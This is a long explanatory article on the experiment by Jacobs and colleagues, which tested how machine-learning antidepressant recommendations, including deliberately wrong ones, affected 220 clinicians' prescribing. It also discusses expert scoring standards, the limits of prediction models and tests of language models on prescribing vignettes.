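# How machine-learning treatment recommendations affect clinicians' prescribing decisions

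## Antidepressant choice and what a model can offer the prescriber

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, predictions or warnings about a particular patient. Simple versions warn that two drugs interact. Newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in the records of many past patients and apply them to the current one, and may rank one treatment above the others. A recommendation affects the patient only if the clinician acts on it, so its value depends on what the clinician would have prescribed anyway and whether the advice changes that choice for better or worse.

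In August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested the effect of machine-learning recommendations on 220 American clinicians, who chose antidepressants for written patient cases with and without them (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). The team included computer scientists at Harvard and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital's Center for Quantitative Health. Several of them had already built models that predict, from hospital records, how a patient's antidepressant treatment will go.

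### Why the choice is hard

Major depressive disorder (depression) causes low mood and loss of interest in daily life, along with changes in sleep, energy, appetite and concentration, and sometimes thoughts of suicide. More than 15% of Americans have it at some point in their lives, according to *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021). Many drugs treat it, but on average none is clearly the most effective. *Predicting treatment dropout after antidepressant initiation* (Pradier, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) cites a large meta-analysis of 21 antidepressants that found differences in how often patients stopped treatment early, but not in efficacy. *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* (Hughes, Pradier and colleagues, 2020), however, cites the same meta-analysis for the view that newer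 antidepressants are also similar in overall tolerability. Either way, the averages hide wide variation between patients.

In practice, prescribers choose between antidepressants based on the details of the case. They tend to favour a sedating drug for someone with insomnia and bupropion for someone who cannot concentrate. Venlafaxine is less attractive for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. Patients also differ in which side effects they are willing to tolerate, and health records seldom include that information.

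Guidelines narrow the choice of antidepressant, but prescribers still have to choose among drugs that are ranked equally. The widely followed guidelines of the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments sort 25 antidepressants into first-, second- and third-line treatments, and the later lines often have worse side effects or more drug interactions. Most mental health care starts in primary care, where appointments in the United States average about 20 minutes. The primary care clinicians whom Jacobs, He and colleagues interviewed commonly said they knew little about antidepressants other than selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most widely prescribed class.

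So clinicians proceed by trial and error. Success usually means remission, defined as symptoms below a low cutoff on a rating scale, and about one third of patients do not reach it after up to four antidepressant trials. That figure comes from STAR\*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), which enrolled 4,041 outpatients and offered those who did not recover up to four treatments in turn. *Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder* lists the cumulative remission rates, on a questionnaire that patients filled in, as 37%, 56%, 62% and 67% over the four steps. The second treatment therefore brought remission to about 30% of the patients who were still ill, and the third and fourth to only 13 or 14% each. Part of that fall is presumably because the remaining patients were the hardest to treat, but it does suggest that the early choices are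 the most important to get right.

The 67% remission figure is probably too high, so the one third of patients left without remission is better read as a minimum. The trial's own report, *Acute and longer-term outcomes in depressed outpatients* (Rush, Trivedi and colleagues, 2006), counts 3,671 patients at the first step and 123 at the fourth. Rush told PsychiatryOnline that the 67% "assumes no dropouts". According to *Restoring STAR\*D*, a reanalysis of the trial's patient-level data, the original investigators used a remission measure chosen after the fact and counted patients who should have been left out. Earlier reanalyses by the same researchers had found markedly lower remission rates.

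### Two predictions from health records

Choosing an antidepressant often involves trial and error, and the patient's electronic health record lists each prescription and switch alongside codes for diagnoses and procedures. A model can learn from thousands of these records which patients stayed on a drug and which stopped, then score a new patient by similarity to these patients. The experiment's screens showed two such scores beside each drug. Stability is the predicted likelihood that the patient will keep taking the drug for at least three months, and dropout is the risk that the patient will stop. The numbers on the screens were invented, but both scores are based on real models.

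Hughes and colleagues built the stability model from the records of 81,630 adults at two academic medical centres in New England. Coded records contain no reliable measure of remission, so the team used continued prescribing as a proxy, reasoning that clinicians renew drugs that work and otherwise drop or supplement them. A stretch of treatment counted as stable if it included at least two prescriptions at least 30 days apart, lasted at least 90 days, and had a valid prescription in place on at least 80% of the days. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect, since a patient can take a drug for months when it does very little.

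The models predicted outcomes only modestly well. Their accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a patient who reached stability higher than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best general model, which estimated whether a patient would become stable on any antidepressant, reached 0.661 and did just as well at the second hospital, whose records the team had not used in training. Separate models for each of 11 drugs did slightly worse, averaging 0.647, although the team had expected them to do better. The models could somewhat predict which patients would become stable on treatment, but they were little help in predicting which drug would work for a given patient. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be because much of the response to antidepressants is not specific to the drug.

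They also tested the models as advisers by checking, where the record showed it either way, whether each patient had ever been stable on any of a model's top three drugs. The best model scored 0.622. Recommending the same three common drugs to every patient scored 0.602, as did the clinicians' actual prescriptions, which usually named a single drug. Adding common drugs to bring the clinicians' choices up to three raised their score to 0.637. The comparison is rough because the model could be scored on fewer than half of the patients, but it gives no reason to think that this model would prescribe better than a clinician.

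The choice between separate codes and broader themes matters for anyone who wants to show clinicians a model's reasons. Hughes, Hope and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation*, developed a way to train a model to group codes that tend to occur together into a few themes while still predicting the outcome. In the 2020 study, a simple classifier predicted stability about as well from ten such themes, one of them recognisable as back or joint pain, as from 9,256 separate codes plus demographic data (0.627 against 0.628).

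Dropout was somewhat easier to predict. Pradier and colleagues defined it as less than 90 days of prescriptions followed by no psychiatric care of any kind, and counted only patients who still appeared elsewhere in the health system, to exclude those who had moved away. Patients dropped out after 23.77% of 70,121 medication changes, with rates ranging from 20.78% for venlafaxine to 27.71% for paroxetine. The models had a mean AUC of 0.69. Among the tenth of prescriptions with the highest predicted risk, nearly half ended in dropout, compared with about a quarter overall.

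Pradier and colleagues proposed two uses. If a clinician has already chosen a drug and the predicted risk of dropout is high, the clinician could call the patient or schedule an earlier return visit. If several drugs are reasonable, the software could rank them by predicted dropout. The second use resembles a treatment recommendation, but it has weaker support because the researchers could not rule out that the models had partly learned which patients drop out of treatment in general. A list with a separate score for each drug would suggest that a model distinguishes between drugs better than either study could show.

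When Jacobs, He and colleagues showed prototypes to ten primary care clinicians, the clinicians responded fairly well to the dropout score, which they saw as a prompt to follow up sooner. The stability score was less popular. Some could not see how it would change what they did, and one worried that a supposedly stable patient might be suffering side effects at home and not getting in touch.

### What reviewers make of the models

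Reviews of the wider field reach similar conclusions. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,370 records and found 19 studies of models that predict outcomes under two or more drug treatments. AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, but the high values came mostly from small studies that tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Seven studies tested their models on outside data, and their results were generally more modest.

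The review's main criticism is that most of the 19 studies did not formally distinguish prognostic features from predictive ones. A prognostic feature predicts how a patient will do whatever the drug, while a predictive feature, as the term is used here, predicts that the patient will do better on one drug than on another. Only predictive features help a prescriber choose between drugs. Just one study had a single model that ranked treatments for an individual patient. It covered ten treatments and had an AUC of 0.65. Its developers estimated by simulation that following the model would raise remission by roughly ten percentage points, to about 54%, compared with assigning drugs at random, which is not what clinicians do.

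In *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder*, Ntam, Huebner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies, six of which had any external validation. They concluded that the models do not yet show sufficient applicability and utility for clinics in the European Union. Arnold, Janzing and Hommersom (2024), in *Machine learning for antidepressant treatment selection in depression*, judged the value for clinical practice "still limited". Clinicians may not predict any better, however. Only one of the externally validated models that Ntam and colleagues examined had been compared with clinicians. In that comparison, 23 clinicians forecast the outcomes of 26 patients and did worse than both chance and the model. Only trials in patients can show whether patients recover more often when their clinician has such a tool.

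### Following advice too far, or not far enough

Even a good model, if one exists, will be wrong about some patients, and clinicians can make two kinds of error in using it. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when the software ranks venlafaxine first for a patient with hypertensive heart disease and the clinician prescribes it. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation that is better than one's own choice, as when the software recommends a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep and the clinician prescribes their usual drug, which does not help the insomnia.

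Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a clinician might check a patient's cardiac history when a colleague suggests venlafaxine but skip the check when a computer does. Overreliance can also come from limited knowledge. A family doctor who knows little about antidepressants other than SSRIs may accept a bad suggestion because nothing about it looks odd.

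Much work on decision support takes for granted that these errors will be rare enough not to matter. Jacobs and colleagues describe the assumption, common in machine learning, that a person working with a model will do better than either the person or the model alone. A little algebra shows how much this asks. Treat every prescription as simply right or wrong, and suppose that advice matters only where clinician and model disagree about a case and one of them is right. Let *c* be the share of cases that the clinician gets right unaided, *g* the share in which the model is right and the clinician alone would be wrong, and *h* the share in which it is the other way round. The model alone is then right in *c* + *g* − *h* of cases. If the clinician accepts the good advice in a fraction *r* of the *g* cases, and gives way to the bad advice in a fraction *w* of the *h* cases, the pair is right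 in

*c* + *rg* − *wh*

of cases. Underreliance is 1 − *r*, and overreliance is *w*. The pair beats the clinician if *rg* > *wh*, and beats the model if (1 − *w*)*h* > (1 − *r*)*g*.

In an invented example, the clinician alone is right in 50% of cases. The model is right where the clinician is wrong in 20% of cases, and wrong where the clinician is right in 10%, so the model alone is right in 60%. A clinician who accepts half of the model's good advice and half of its bad advice would be right in 55%. Whenever the clinician accepts good and bad advice at the same rate, the result falls between the clinician's accuracy and the model's. To beat both, the clinician has to tell good advice from bad. Accepting 80% of the good advice and 30% of the bad would give 63%.

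The safety case for advisory software depends on the same ability. A developer can defend a model that is sometimes wrong on the ground that it only advises and a qualified person decides. The lower *w* is, the stronger this defence. Testing a model on stored records measures *c* + *g* − *h* at best and gives no information about *r* or *w*, which depend on the people using the model. Jacobs and colleagues studied users directly and found that they scored no higher with recommendations than without. To count errors, though, the team first had to decide which drug was right for each patient, which is also a matter of judgement because two dozen antidepressants have similar average efficacy.

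## Deciding which prescriptions count as correct

A few antidepressant choices are clearly wrong, such as giving bupropion, which can cause seizures, to someone with a history of them. Most choices are harder to judge, and the patients in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes to check. The researchers instead asked a panel of experts and counted the panel's most common answer as correct.

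### From five ratings to one score

The panel consisted of five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice. For each of the experiment's five written patient cases, each panelist rated 24 antidepressants on a scale where 0 was the worst choice, 0.5 a fair choice and 1 the best. The most common of the five ratings became the drug's score for that patient. A clinician who prescribed the drug received that score as their accuracy score for the case. The researchers also used the scores to decide which recommendations to present as right and which as wrong.

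Suppose a patient sleeps badly, cannot concentrate and has already tried one SSRI without success. The experts might rate four drugs as follows (the ratings are invented).

| Drug | Five ratings | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Venlafaxine | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sertraline | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bupropion | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | tie | 0.5 |

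Under the mode, mirtazapine and venlafaxine both score 1, although two of the five experts consider venlafaxine one of the worst options. Sertraline scores only 0.5, although nobody objects to it and its mean rating is higher than venlafaxine's. One eccentric rater cannot move the mode, and with five raters and three grades, a single most common rating always comes from at least three experts. But the mode does not reflect how strongly the other experts disagreed.

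The panel splits on bupropion because two rules of thumb conflict. The drug suits patients who cannot concentrate, but this patient also needs sleep. Perlis (2023), in *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, observes that the choice may become more arbitrary when rules conflict. With two votes for 1 and two for 0, there is no single mode, and the drug could reasonably score 0, 0.5 or 1. Random ratings would tie 37% of the time. Experts presumably tie less often, but some ties are likely among 120 scores, and the published methods section has no rule for them.

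The list of 24 drugs also limits what can count as a good answer. The team dropped any choice outside the list from the analysis. The experiment did not include drug combinations or non-drug treatments, so a psychiatrist who would have added a second drug or started psychotherapy could not get credit for it.

### What an average of 0.357 means

Without a recommendation, the 220 clinicians had an average accuracy score of 0.357. Each prescription scored one if it was the best choice, a half if it was fair and zero if it was poor, so this average does not mean that 35.7% of choices were right. For example, a clinician who wrote two best, three fair and five poor prescriptions would average 0.35, as would one who wrote seven fair and three poor, even though the second gave fewer patients a poor drug.

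The number also depends on the marking scheme. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), the first report of the same data, used a four-point scale: 0 for the worst choice, 1 for a poor one, 2 for a reasonable one and 3 for the best. On that scale, the clinicians averaged 1.691 without recommendations, which is 56% of the maximum rather than 36%, although the prescriptions were the same or nearly the same.

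Together, the two averages give a rough idea of how the choices divided. Suppose the team turned four grades into three by scoring both "worst" and "poor" as 0, "reasonable" as 0.5 and "best" as 1. (Merging any other neighbouring pair of grades would give impossible results.) If *b*, *r* and *p* are the shares of best, reasonable and poor choices, then

3*b* + 2*r* + *p* = 1.691

*b* + *r*/2 = 0.357

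The standard deviation in the 2019 report, 0.809, provides a third equation. The solution is about 20% best choices, 32% reasonable, 46% poor and 2% worst. This is only a reconstruction, and it assumes that the two reports cover nearly the same prescriptions. But it suggests that the panel considered about half of the clinicians' unaided choices at least reasonable, and only about one in five the best. Perlis, a member of the team, later wrote that clinicians had selected an optimal treatment for 36% of vignettes, which appears to treat the average as a percentage.

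The average score of all 24 drugs would also help show whether 0.357 is low, because a clinician choosing at random from the list would get that score on average. If the panel gave most drugs a 0, 0.357 might be well above chance.

### Whether another panel would agree

All five raters came from the northeastern United States. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but add that the raters had taught continuing education programmes nationally and internationally. The clinicians were recruited through social media, and 195 of the 220 worked in psychiatry. Their scores could mean that most practising psychiatrists choose antidepressants rather badly, or could partly reflect how their training differs from the raters'. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody outside the panel scored the same vignettes.

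Later work suggests that the second explanation is plausible. Three specialists with more than 20 years' experience each ranked treatments for the same 50 vignettes of bipolar depression, meaning depressive episodes in people who also have periods of mania or a milder form of it. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

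The most direct test comes from Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*. Two experts chose the best next drug treatment for each of 20 invented patients whose depression had resisted earlier treatment. Other expert psychopharmacologists, given the same cases, named the pair's first choice in only 9 of 140 answers (6.4%). The kappa was 0.03, which implies that chance alone would have produced a match 3 or 4% of the time. A sample of community clinicians named it slightly more often, in 12 of 91 answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

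If experts score this badly by other experts' standards, a low score is weak evidence that someone prescribes badly. However, the antidepressant experiment used more lenient scoring, with full credit for any drug with a mode of 1 and half credit for a fair one, whereas Perlis and colleagues counted only a match with the single top choice. Experts may also disagree more about treatment-resistant depression than about the choice of a second antidepressant.

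The experiment's main comparison can still be valid if the standard is biased, because the same clinicians chose with and without recommendations and their choices were scored the same way in both conditions. A regional preference for one drug would lower everyone's results in both. The standard matters more for judging whether a recommendation is wrong. Venlafaxine is a poor choice for a patient with hypertensive heart disease according to published guidelines as well as the panel, so that judgment does not depend on five people's habits. But if a drug scored 0 only because three northeastern experts disliked it, a clinician from elsewhere who accepted it would not obviously be making a mistake.

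### Other ways to set the standard

In the studies of bipolar and treatment-resistant depression, the experts ranked the five best next treatments and also listed treatments that were poor or contraindicated. These lists distinguish a near miss from a dangerous error, which a single average cannot do, but they take more of the experts' time. Partial rankings are also hard to compare statistically, so the main reported result tends to be whether someone matched the top choice, on which experts seem to agree least.

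The way experts' lists are combined also affects which prescriptions count as correct. In the bipolar study, the best drug was the one with the best average rank across three experts, but a drug counted as poor if even one of them listed it as poor. This rule is sensible if the aim is to catch harm, but a larger panel would find more poor choices in the same set of prescriptions because more people could object.

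Experts can also discuss cases until they agree. *Next-Step Treatment Options for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) describes ten psychiatrists who did this with a version of the Delphi method, in which a group answers rounds of surveys to work towards a consensus. All ten worked at the Mayo Clinic Depression Center, so their consensus, like that of the five northeastern raters, might not hold elsewhere.

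Judging prescriptions by patient outcomes would avoid having to decide whose opinion to trust. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with whether patients recovered. But an outcome is weak evidence of whether a particular prescription was correct. Only 30 to 40% of patients reach remission within 12 weeks on their first antidepressant, so most will still be ill after a sensible choice. Some of those who recover would have done so on any drug or none, and nobody observes how the same patient would have done on the alternative.

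Large groups can average out this noise, but large trials are expensive. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 370 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in remission from 35% to 45%. By contrast, Jacobs and colleagues recruited their clinicians in two days and paid each with a $20 gift card. Health records are cheaper to use than trials, but continued prescribing is only an indirect measure of recovery. Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-informed treatment recommendations in psychiatry* that treatment recommendation systems perform poorly largely because the usual clinical data predict so little about individuals. They hope that the language of interviews and clinical notes will predict more.

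Expert ratings are probably the only practical way to decide which prescriptions count as correct in a quick experiment on how clinicians respond to advice. The ratings would be more convincing if a second panel from another region also rated the drugs, and if the wrong recommendations included only drugs that both panels reject.

### How often language models get it wrong

Jacobs and colleagues wrote the experiment's recommendations themselves, so its error rate can't be used to estimate how often real software is wrong. Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on similar vignettes.

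Perlis gave GPT-4 ten vignettes from the antidepressant project in April 2023, five times each, and asked it to sort the listed drugs into four grades from best to bad or contraindicated. In 38 of the 50 runs, its best choices included at least one drug that the experts considered optimal. In 24 runs, it rated at least one poor or contraindicated drug as best or good. Repeating the question made little difference to whether it chose an optimal drug, since it did so in all five runs for seven vignettes and in none for two.

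Some of the model's mistakes contradicted rules it had just generated. For instance, its output listed mirtazapine-like weight gain as undesirable in obese patients but often still rated drugs that cause weight gain as good options for them. In one run, the output included bupropion's seizure risk and then listed the drug as a good option for a patient with past seizures. The model also generated nonexistent interactions, such as one between SSRIs and the antibiotic amoxicillin.

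Perlis compares GPT-4's 76% success rate with the clinicians' 36%, but this overstates GPT-4's advantage. Apart from the problem with the 36%, each clinician had to pick one drug, while GPT-4 could place several in its top grade and needed only one of them to be right.

In the bipolar study, researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo an excerpt from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 guidelines and asked it to name the five best treatments for each of 50 patients. They presented each patient 20 times, changing only race and gender, and the model put the experts' top choice first in 508 of the 1,000 answers. The table compares the model's results with its results without the guidelines and with those of 27 community clinicians.

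| | Experts' top choice ranked first | Experts' top choice among the five | At least one poor choice among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with guidelines | 50.8% | 94.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 23.4% | 90.6% | 10.8% |
| Community clinicians | 23.0% | 58.4% | 22.0% |

The guidelines more than doubled the rate of agreement on the top choice but did not reduce the number of poor suggestions. About one list in eight still contained a drug that at least one expert had warned against. That was a lower rate than the clinicians', although 27 volunteers is a small sample for comparison.

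For treatment-resistant depression, Perlis and colleagues gave a summary of the guidelines to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. The model matched two experts' first choice in 114 of 320 answers (35.6%) and never suggested a treatment on their list of poor ones. It agreed with the two experts far more often than other specialists did, possibly because the two experts stayed close to the guidelines while the other specialists relied more on their own practice. If so, the model is good at predicting the two experts' answers, which may or may not be good prescribing.

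These models are now old, and no one seems to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 66 studies, of which 14 concerned clinical decision support. Only seven of the 66 were prospective. Even for screening and diagnosis, the most studied use, only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had enough comparable results to pool.

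Newer models have done reasonably well on a related task. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 assessed symptoms from transcripts of simulated interviews and scored at the 64th percentile of a group of mostly early-career clinicians. The standard was again a consensus of three experts, but these experts were trainers in a symptom-rating system with written definitions, and no such system exists for choosing an antidepressant. Perlis said that current models still give incorrect answers about 10% of the time, according to *Psychiatric Times* (2026). He was urging caution about AI tools in general, and suicide-risk models in particular, so the figure is not an error rate for prescribing.

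*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of treatment advice, compared 41 models' recommendations on 19 vignettes without an answer key, because experts disagree on the right treatment. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Twenty-nine of the 41 models also rated every option for the same cases from −3 to +3 as an initial treatment. Of 202 commonly recommended medications, counted separately for each condition, 27 had an average rating below zero.

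The 13% figure is not an error rate, because many of these drugs were reasonable later options that the models had recommended with conditions. For example, nearly every response that mentioned an antipsychotic for obsessive-compulsive disorder presented it as an addition when the first drug had not worked well enough. The method can show that a model contradicts itself but not that it is wrong, so a model that consistently preferred a bad drug would pass. Flathers and colleagues also cite recent work by Perlis showing that a model's recommendations for depression can shift without any change to its trained parameters or its instructions. An error rate measured once may therefore not apply to the same model a few months later.

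## Building an experiment with deliberately wrong recommendations

Researchers can't test whether clinicians catch a model's bad advice without giving them bad advice, which would put patients at risk in a clinic. Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025) note in *Development of GROVE*, a guideline for reporting vignette experiments in health care, that experimental manipulation is often unethical in clinical settings. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used written vignettes and made up the recommendations themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

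### What each clinician saw

Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios online, in random order. Five were baseline scenarios, one for each vignette, with no recommendation. The other 12 paired a vignette with a recommendation, with two correct recommendations for every incorrect one. Four explanation conditions divided the 12 evenly, which implies this layout:

| Explanation shown | No recommendation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
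|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | | |
| None | | 2 | 1 |
| Placebo | | 2 | 1 |
| Feature-based | | 2 | 1 |
| Heuristic-based | | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The two-to-one ratio of correct to incorrect recommendations may be left over from a factor that the 2021 article does not mention. In their 2019 workshop report, Jacobs and colleagues also varied whether the recommended drug was commonly prescribed (an SSRI) or less common. Two kinds of correct drug and one incorrect drug for each explanation condition would make 12 scenarios, but this reason for the ratio is only a guess from the arithmetic.

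Each of the five vignettes gave the patient's name, age and employment status, how long the depression had lasted, and which SSRI the patient had already tried without success. It also included one contraindication, meaning a reason to avoid certain drugs, and a second one that was irrelevant to the choice. All the patients were between 33 and 43, so that age would not affect the decision. Because an SSRI had already failed, the clinician was always choosing a second treatment. The workshop report found that clinicians have especially little guidance at this stage. Two psychiatrists helped develop the cases.

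In the 12 scenarios with advice, the clinician also saw a list of five antidepressants, each with invented stability and dropout scores, and the first drug was highlighted. This top drug always had a stability score between 0.70 and 0.80 and a dropout risk between 0.01 and 0.11, so clinicians could not use the scores to spot a wrong recommendation. These dropout risks were also low compared with real records, in which Pradier and colleagues found a dropout rate of almost 24%, more than twice the highest risk that the experiment gave to a top drug.

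With no explanation, the clinician saw only the list and its scores. The placebo explanation stated that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which are standard diagnosis codes, and gave no information about the individual case. The feature-based explanation highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The heuristic-based explanation showed the prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for insomnia. Two academic psychopharmacologists had compiled the full set of rules.

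The clinician then chose an antidepressant and rated, on scales from 1 to 5, their confidence in the choice and how much the recommendation had helped. Jacobs's slides about the project, *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, list one more question, about how often the clinician prescribes the chosen drug.

### Venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease

One vignette described a patient with hypertensive heart disease, or heart damage from long-standing high blood pressure. In the correct version, the first drug on the list was one that the expert panel had given the top score. To make the incorrect version, the team replaced that drug with venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, and left the other four unchanged.

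To catch the error, a clinician had to notice the heart disease, remember that venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, and give that more weight than a stability score such as 0.76. Choosing a better drug was then fairly easy, because the panel considered the other four on the list reasonable. Real software might not list such good alternatives, since a model that overlooked the heart disease when ranking the first drug could overlook it when ranking the others too.

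The slides give two more examples of incorrect recommendations. Mirtazapine is sedating, so it is a poor choice for a patient with fatigue. Bupropion is a poor choice for a suicidal patient, for whom prescribers favour drugs that are safer in overdose. Each error breaks a rule about safety or side effects that a psychiatrist could be expected to know.

### What the design choices cost

Because the team invented the recommendations, it could set how often they were wrong and how badly. Eight of the simulated system's 12 top drugs scored 1 and four scored 0, an average of 0.667, so a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have done much better than the clinicians' unaided average of 0.357. However, the wrong recommendation was always the panel's lowest-scoring drug, whereas a real model would presumably often recommend a middling drug with a less obvious drawback. The experiment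 gives little information about errors of that kind, which are harder to spot but do less damage.

The team labelled each recommendation as the output of a different machine-learning model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of a single model's accuracy. Otherwise, a clinician who caught one bad recommendation early might have discounted all the rest. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans overall.

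Prescribers in practice would use the same software for months. They might learn where it tends to go wrong, or stop checking because it is usually right. Neither can happen in the antidepressant experiment, where every recommendation comes from an unfamiliar model. Dratsch and colleagues instead used one supposed AI product in a study of mammogram reading that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They showed 27 radiologists its suggestions, made the first ten correct to establish its credibility, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Their design is closer to how trust builds up at work, while the antidepressant design is better for measuring how a clinician judges a single piece of advice on its merits.

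The experiment was also within-subject. Every clinician made decisions under every condition, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out of the comparison. This design produced 3,740 decisions from only 220 people. The team calculated that 200 participants would give it a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small.

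The weakness of a within-subject design is that one scenario can influence the next. Here the risk was greater because the 17 scenarios were built from only five vignettes, so each clinician saw each patient three or four times on average, with a new name and age. Since the order was random, a clinician might make the "unaided" decision about a patient after already seeing advice about the same patient.

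The published description allows a rough estimate of how often this happened. Suppose that the software picked one of the five vignettes at random for each of the 12 scenarios with advice. If a particular patient appears in *k* of them, the baseline scenario for that patient comes first with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Averaged over the possible values of *k*, this is

(1 − 0.8¹³) / (13 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

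In nearly two thirds of the baseline scenarios, the clinician had already seen a list of recommended drugs for that patient. By a similar calculation, a clinician who saw an incorrect recommendation had about an even chance of having already seen a correct one for the same patient. Clinicians who remembered the earlier list could have used it, which would hide some of the effect of both good and bad advice. The team adjusted its analysis for display order, which accounts for fatigue or practice but not for a clinician remembering a particular drug for a particular patient. Nobody knows how many clinicians noticed the repetition, but a second patient in their thirties with hypertensive heart disease and a failed SSRI might well have seemed familiar.

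Having only five vignettes also limits how far the results generalise. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, recommend using several versions of whatever is under study, because the quirks of a single version can otherwise produce the result. The incorrect condition had perhaps five pairings of a patient with a bad drug. If clinicians like venlafaxine, or rarely think about blood pressure, one pairing could account for a good part of any effect. The team adjusted for the vignette, which accounts for some patients being harder than others but can't show what would happen with a patient outside the five.

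*Bridging the experience gap*, a study of AI assistance for anaesthetists, had all 48 participants answer the same 20 scenarios. Its statistical model treated both the participants and the scenarios as samples from larger groups. This makes it harder to reach statistical significance when the effect varies a lot between scenarios, which is appropriate if the aim is to generalise to other cases.

The antidepressant team's main analysis accounted for each clinician giving many answers, but its follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions treated the answers as independent. Sheringham and colleagues warn that ignoring such grouping can make a result look more certain than it is. Here it could make a result look either more or less certain, because each clinician answered under all the conditions being compared.

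### Who took part

The team recruited on 17 and 18 August 2019 through social media and snowball sampling, in which participants invite people they know. One advertisement appeared on a Facebook page for continuing medical education.

In those two days, 240 people completed the experiment. The team removed 20 of them because they had less than a year's experience prescribing antidepressants (6), gave no medical specialty (3) or responded from outside the United States (12). These counts add up to 21, so presumably one person met two criteria.

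The 220 who remained were aged 27 to 81, with a mean of 42.5, and had prescribed antidepressants for between one and 50 years, with a median of ten. Of these, 195 worked in psychiatry, 18 in primary care and seven in other specialties, so the sample represents primary care poorly. Psychiatrists should be better than family doctors at spotting a bad antidepressant choice, so the experiment may understate the risk for family doctors, who are the most likely to want the software.

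Participants also chose to take part, and an online study of machine learning may attract people interested in the subject. Of the 220 participants, 96 described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems like a lot for practising psychiatrists in 2019.

The team excluded clinicians' decisions to prescribe any drug outside the experts' list. The degrees of freedom published for the accuracy tests depend on how many answers each test included. Working backwards from these gives 893 of the 1,100 baseline decisions and 2,120 of the 2,640 decisions with advice. About a fifth of the prescriptions were therefore excluded, in almost equal proportions with and without advice. The equal proportions are reassuring for the comparison, but a fifth is a large share when the list covers nearly all the common antidepressants. Drug combinations and tied expert ratings may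 account for some of the exclusions.

Some respondents may also not have been clinicians, though this is only an inference from the recruitment method, and no published evidence shows that it happened. Online surveys that offer gift cards attract fraud. In *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality*, Pozzar, Hammer and colleagues (2020) advertised a survey for ovarian cancer patients on Twitter and Facebook and offered a $15 gift card. Within seven hours they had 271 completed surveys, of which they classed 256 as fraudulent and 15 as suspicious. All the respondents had passed a test meant to keep out bots, and most had named a real American cancer centre and a postcode in the same region. In *Social Media Recruitment in Indigenous and Native American Populations*, researchers who offered $30 discarded 73% of their early responses as suspected fraud.

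The antidepressant experiment had some of the same features, including a gift card, quick recruitment through social media and self-reported specialties. The article describes no medical licence checks or fraud screening. But an advertisement on a continuing medical education page mostly reaches clinicians, as do invitations from colleagues. Respondents also had to choose antidepressants for 17 patients, which is harder to fake convincingly than a satisfaction questionnaire.

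It's unclear how any impostors would have changed the results. Those who picked drugs at random would have lowered the scores in every condition and made differences harder to detect, while those who copied the first drug on the list to finish quickly would have made clinicians look more gullible than they are.

### How close the vignettes come to practice

Sheringham and colleagues cite validation studies in which clinicians' answers to vignettes matched their stated intentions and behaviour more closely than medical records or recorded consultations did, partly because doctors do not write down everything they do. *Surveys in clinical research* notes that vignettes cost little and that researchers can randomise their details. However, most of the evidence that vignettes are a valid measure of clinicians' performance comes from low-risk conditions, and written cases summarise and standardise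 what a doctor would have to find out from a patient.

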